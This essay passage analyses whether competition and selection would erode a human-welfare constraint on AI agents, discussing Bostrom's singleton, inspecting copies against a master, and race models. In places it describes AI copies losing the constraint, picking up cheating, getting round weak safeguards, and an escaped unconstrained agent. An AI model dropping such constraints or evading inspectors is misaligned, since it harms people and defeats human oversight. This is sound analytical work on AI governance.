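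Selection could favour AIs constrained by human welfare if they shared the fate of their people, because an AI that harmed its people would then harm its own prospects. In 2023, Rainey described how this could happen. Suppose the law required everyone to have a personal AI, and required parents to copy the contents of theirs to a new device for each child. Each person and their AI would form a pair, and these pairs would vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. An AI whose owner had no children would leave no copies. Rainey suspects that inheritance from a single parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria, because two AI lineages in one family could compete at the child's expense.

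The proposal faces several objections, some from Rainey himself. Selection on such pairs would favour AIs whose owners raised many children, even if the owners were unhappy or had little freedom, because evolutionary success is not the same as welfare. It would also not protect strangers unless harming them reduced the pair's own success.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns that people could also become essential but subordinate, much as mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus. It adds that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg takes a calmer view in the Max Planck release, noting that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a form of organisation can be stable without its parts living well. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become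 a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg find it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive.

It is also doubtful that the process would start. An AI that one company updates centrally does not reproduce along with families, so it can change which people succeed without being subject to the same selection. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt considers it unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could come under this kind of selection, and proposes replicating organisations as a better candidate.

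Whole societies are also unlikely candidates. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human social evolution may have involved major transitions, but not the creation of new evolutionary individuals. Rainey agrees that societies do not leave offspring as beehives do. One society may replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain.

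The largest obstacle may be that AI generations are much shorter than human ones. Suppose children inherit their parents' AI, but people can also switch to a competing product, and the constraint reduces an AI's growth in each generation by 2%. A human generation of 25 years contains between 25 and 100 AI generations. Over that time, the ratio of constrained to unconstrained AIs would fall to between 60% and 13% of its starting value. To make up for this, people with constrained AIs would have to have between 1.7 and 7.5 times as many children as everyone else.

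A law against switching would remove that competition, but it would give great power to whoever decided what the devices contained. In Rainey's worst case, political, cultural or religious groups use the inherited AI to steer people's behaviour towards the groups' goals, so the AI would serve those groups even though it shared its owner's fate.

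## A single dominant system, or common rules for all

A country that holds its AI agents to the human-welfare constraint can fall behind one that doesn't, just as a constrained agent can lose to an unconstrained one. The constraint would stop being a competitive disadvantage if one system became so dominant that it had no rivals, or if all rivals had to follow the same rules.

### Bostrom's argument

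In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that competition could eliminate everything people value even while intelligence and technology kept advancing. He imagined human minds running as software, in populations that could double within days. Some would keep their friendships, games and music, while others would work without rest or replace parts of themselves with specialised modules until nothing conscious remained. Bostrom called the first group eudaemonic agents, from the Greek for flourishing. They spend resources on things that do not help them multiply, so the others multiply faster. An AI agent constrained by human welfare has the same disadvantage because it spends resources on people.

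The first of two remedies Bostrom considered is to stop the faster-growing variants from appearing. Error correction can keep copies exact, but agents also change as they learn and combine with one another. Some would also aim to multiply as fast as possible from the start. Preventing every such variant might require a society that never changed.

The other remedy is to change which agents grow fastest, for example through taxes. Suppose the constraint costs 2% of income and half a country's agents have it. A 1% tax on the unconstrained agents could pay for a 1% subsidy to the constrained ones, and both types would then grow at the same rate. Bostrom did not want to eliminate all the faster-growing agents, because many would be harmless or useful.

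A single country could introduce this tax, but its AI economy would grow more slowly than that of a country whose agents were all unconstrained. In Bostrom's words, selection would "reemerge at a higher level". He added that governments might foresee this and drop the tax before they fell behind. He concluded that only a singleton, a single power with no rivals, could control evolution.

The argument depends on the assumption that the constraint leaves agents worse off even with the support people give them in return. Bostrom saw no strong reason for or against the equivalent assumption about eudaemonic agents. If well-targeted human support made up for the disadvantage, competition would not remove the constraint and a singleton would be unnecessary.

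### What a singleton would change

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A moral code could also qualify if its followers favoured one another so strongly that everyone else had a reason to adopt it. Chassang's norm enforcers would come close to this kind of singleton if they made up the whole population.

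Bostrom's conclusion is less drastic than it sounds because his definition of a singleton also includes a stable alliance of leading powers. His claim amounts to saying that rules must cover every serious competitor and that someone must be able to enforce them.

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection would no longer hold at the top level under a singleton, because there would be no rival variants. The singleton could give half its output to people without being overtaken. A company that only leads its market could be overtaken if it did the same, unless it could stop its rivals from growing.

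A dominant system with no rivals can protect outsiders without losing customers. But it wouldn't lose customers by harming outsiders either, so the lack of rivals gives it no reason to keep the constraint.

### Selection inside one system

A dominant AI system would probably consist of many copies, and these could compete with one another, as cells in the human body can. The body's cells descend from a single fertilised egg and normally divide only when the body needs them to, but a mutation can make a cell divide faster, and its descendants can form a cancer that kills the body.

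Suppose that a system runs a billion copies, that one copy in a million loses the constraint in each generation, and that constrained copies reproduce 2% less than the rest. After about 490 generations, half of all copies would lack the constraint. If these losses were a hundred times rarer, it would still take only about 720 generations, because most of the increase comes from unconstrained copies reproducing. Accurate copying can preserve the constraint by itself only if errors almost never happen. At one error in a trillion, a billion copies would produce one unconstrained copy every thousand generations on average.

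Correcting errors works much better. If inspectors deleted 5% of the variants in each generation, the deletions would outweigh the variants' 2% advantage, and only about 0.003% of copies would lack the constraint. The system could also make every new copy from one protected master, so an altered copy would leave no descendants however well it performed.

Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that error correction might indefinitely preserve the goals of an artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. If the system drifted, it might be possible to reset it to an earlier state. Human institutions cannot preserve their goals this way, because their members die and successors often disagree with them.

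Comparing copies with a master copy would reveal damaged parameters, but it would miss ideas the copies had picked up from one another, as Vaid's agents picked up cheating. The system could also recreate a market inside itself. If it gave more computing power to the divisions with the best results, divisions that ignored the constraint would expand. If the inspectors were copies of the same model, they could also share its faults.

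### If the dominant system lacks the constraint

The same protection would preserve a bad system. Bostrom warned that a singleton makes all of civilisation depend on one system. When a single state ruins its economy, its rivals may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and more successful neighbours may inspire reform. A singleton has no neighbours, so if it started without the human-welfare constraint, no competitor could show that a constrained system worked better, and error correction would keep restoring the original fault. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) includes values, institutions and the distribution of power among the things that could become locked in.

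Even a system that began with the constraint would give great power to whoever controlled it, because they could remove the constraint from every copy at once. Suppose that each developer has a 30% chance of dropping the constraint. The chance that nobody keeps it is then 30% with one developer and about six in a million with ten who decide independently. But competition makes their decisions far from independent, because the first to drop the constraint puts pressure on the rest.

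Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. Hanson similarly worries that a world government might decay for lack of competition. Chassang notes that agents can police themselves only while production remains largely decentralised, so concentration would also end that policing.

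### Alternatives to a world government

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the historical example of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win territorial conflicts. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

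He thinks that modern experience may lead people to underestimate such pressure. Wealthy societies can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage, and technology has recently changed too fast for selection to take full effect. If technology stopped advancing, selection would have more time. A constraint that imposes a 2% disadvantage, which takes hundreds of generations to disappear, might therefore survive a period of rapid change but decline in a more stable one.

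A world government or strong coordination among independent powers could prevent an evolutionary future. The remaining possibility is a strong advantage for defenders. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there did not have to compete with farmers. Similarly, a country that could defend itself with few resources could keep its AI agents constrained even as its economy fell behind, though this would not help people elsewhere.

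Assadi uses these conditions to calculate a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that no world government will form, a 60% chance that coordination will then fail, and a 50% chance that defenders will then lack a strong advantage. Multiplying these gives a 21% chance that all three conditions will be absent. If their absence makes an evolutionary future inevitable, the probability of that future is at least 21%. It could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi leaves open whether such a future would be good or bad for those living in it.

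Coordination does not always need a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered fishing spots, drew lots for them and moved to the next one each day. They monitored the system themselves. On a larger scale, countries agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Agreements about AI would be harder to verify than agreements about fishing spots. Assadi mentions that rivals might jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, but also describes a 2015 programming contest that shows what could go wrong. The contest asked entrants to write software for nuclear inspections that looked trustworthy but was secretly rigged. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling a weapon it had kept.

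### Races to be first

Even if rivals cannot agree on rules, reducing their number or their hostility might make them more careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

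A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that enmity is 1, the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing anything below 0.2, and it would rather do so than lose. The leader therefore reduces its safety level to 0.3, at which point the runner-up could win only by taking no precautions at all. The better team wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. A larger lead or less enmity would make the leader safer.

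The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with *µ* set to 2. At that value, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
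| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these cases, the risk rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It also rises when teams learn about capabilities, because those that discover a close rival have more reason to take risks. There are exceptions. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capabilities, increasing the number of teams from two to five reduces the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

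Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and encouraging teams to merge. Both could relieve pressure on the human-welfare constraint without creating a monopoly. Their warning about information is harder to apply because their model covers knowledge of developers' capabilities, not their conduct. A test that reveals which developer is ahead may intensify a race, but testing developers for harm to outsiders could help enforce a rule against it.

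### When a safety rule helps

A common rule can also do harm if it stops developers from taking worthwhile risks. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that choose between safe and unsafe development and copy whatever succeeds. An unsafe team works *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of a setback that destroys all its gains.

The most dangerous case is a short race for a large prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 per round of a safe race, unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, and the risk of a setback is 60%. The table shows a team's average payoff, ignoring the small sums it earns along the way.

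| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Each team does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, so unsafe development spreads. A rule that forced both to be safe would raise their payoffs from 30, when both are unsafe, to 50.

More generally, when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, teams are better off if they all develop safely. But safe development spreads without a rule only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), so a rule helps when *p* is between these two values.

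| Speed of unsafe teams | A safety rule makes teams worse off | A safety rule helps | Teams choose safety without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Risk below 17% | 17% to 72% | Above 72% |
| 1.5 times | Below 33% | 33% to 78% | Above 78% |
| 2 times | Below 50% | 50% to 83% | Above 83% |
| 3 times | Below 67% | 67% to 89% | Above 89% |

As the number of teams grows, a rule helps at higher levels of risk too, until no risk is high enough to make teams choose safety without one. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race. Teams that begin safely and then copy their rival's last move do not change the result of a short race.

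If the prize is far away, income along the way matters more and safe development usually prevails. Han and colleagues find that when the risk is also fairly low, teams may be more cautious than is good for them, and that strict monitoring makes this worse.

These results count only the payoffs of the racing teams, but the human-welfare constraint is meant to protect everyone else. Suppose the risk of a setback is 20% and unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast. Two unsafe teams get 60 each and two safe teams get 50 each, so a safety rule lowers their combined payoff by 20. The two unsafe teams have an average of 0.4 setbacks in total. If each setback also harms outsiders by more than 50, the rule prevents more harm than the teams lose and is worth having. Common rules are therefore useful over a wider range of risks than the table shows.

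The model also treats the regulator as fixed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) calls for models in which firms, users and regulators all adapt to one another, because small changes in regulation may have large and lasting effects.

### What a common rule would have to do

A rule only has to make breaking the constraint at least as expensive as keeping it. If the constraint costs 2% of income and inspectors catch one violator in ten each generation, the fine must be about 20% of a generation's income. If they catch only one in a hundred, the fine must be about twice a generation's income, which many violators could not pay. Inspectors could instead remove the agents they catch, which would work as long as the owners could not replace them.

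Müller and colleagues want central control over AI replication. Regulators could enforce this without judging how every agent treats people, because they would only need to know who was making copies. An escaped agent that was no longer constrained by human welfare could then do harm but could not multiply. But the licensed developers would still compete with one another, so they would also need a reason to keep their agents constrained.

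Chassang proposes common rules for research as well. Agents that repeatedly encounter weak safeguards can learn to get around them and pass on what they learn, so a laboratory with poor security endangers everyone else. He suggests that laboratories might register the riskiest experiments with an independent body, and that requirements for containment and incident reporting should become stricter as the danger increases.

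### The situation in December 2026

No developer was close to being a singleton in December 2026. That month, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Three months is about one AI generation at the fastest pace that Lo and Zhao consider, so even the leaders could not ignore their rivals. Developers could also tell from benchmark scores roughly how capable their rivals were. In most of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, the danger is greatest when developers know this.

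Open-weight models were also an obstacle to central control over replication, because no government could recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

Common rules had only begun to develop. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish-language report *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Others could still join. The text, published in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

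Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized the agreement as weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Without common limits, a developer that does more than its rivals to protect people still bears the extra cost alone. Testing and shared alerts could help regulators enforce limits later, but those limits would have to cover more competitors.
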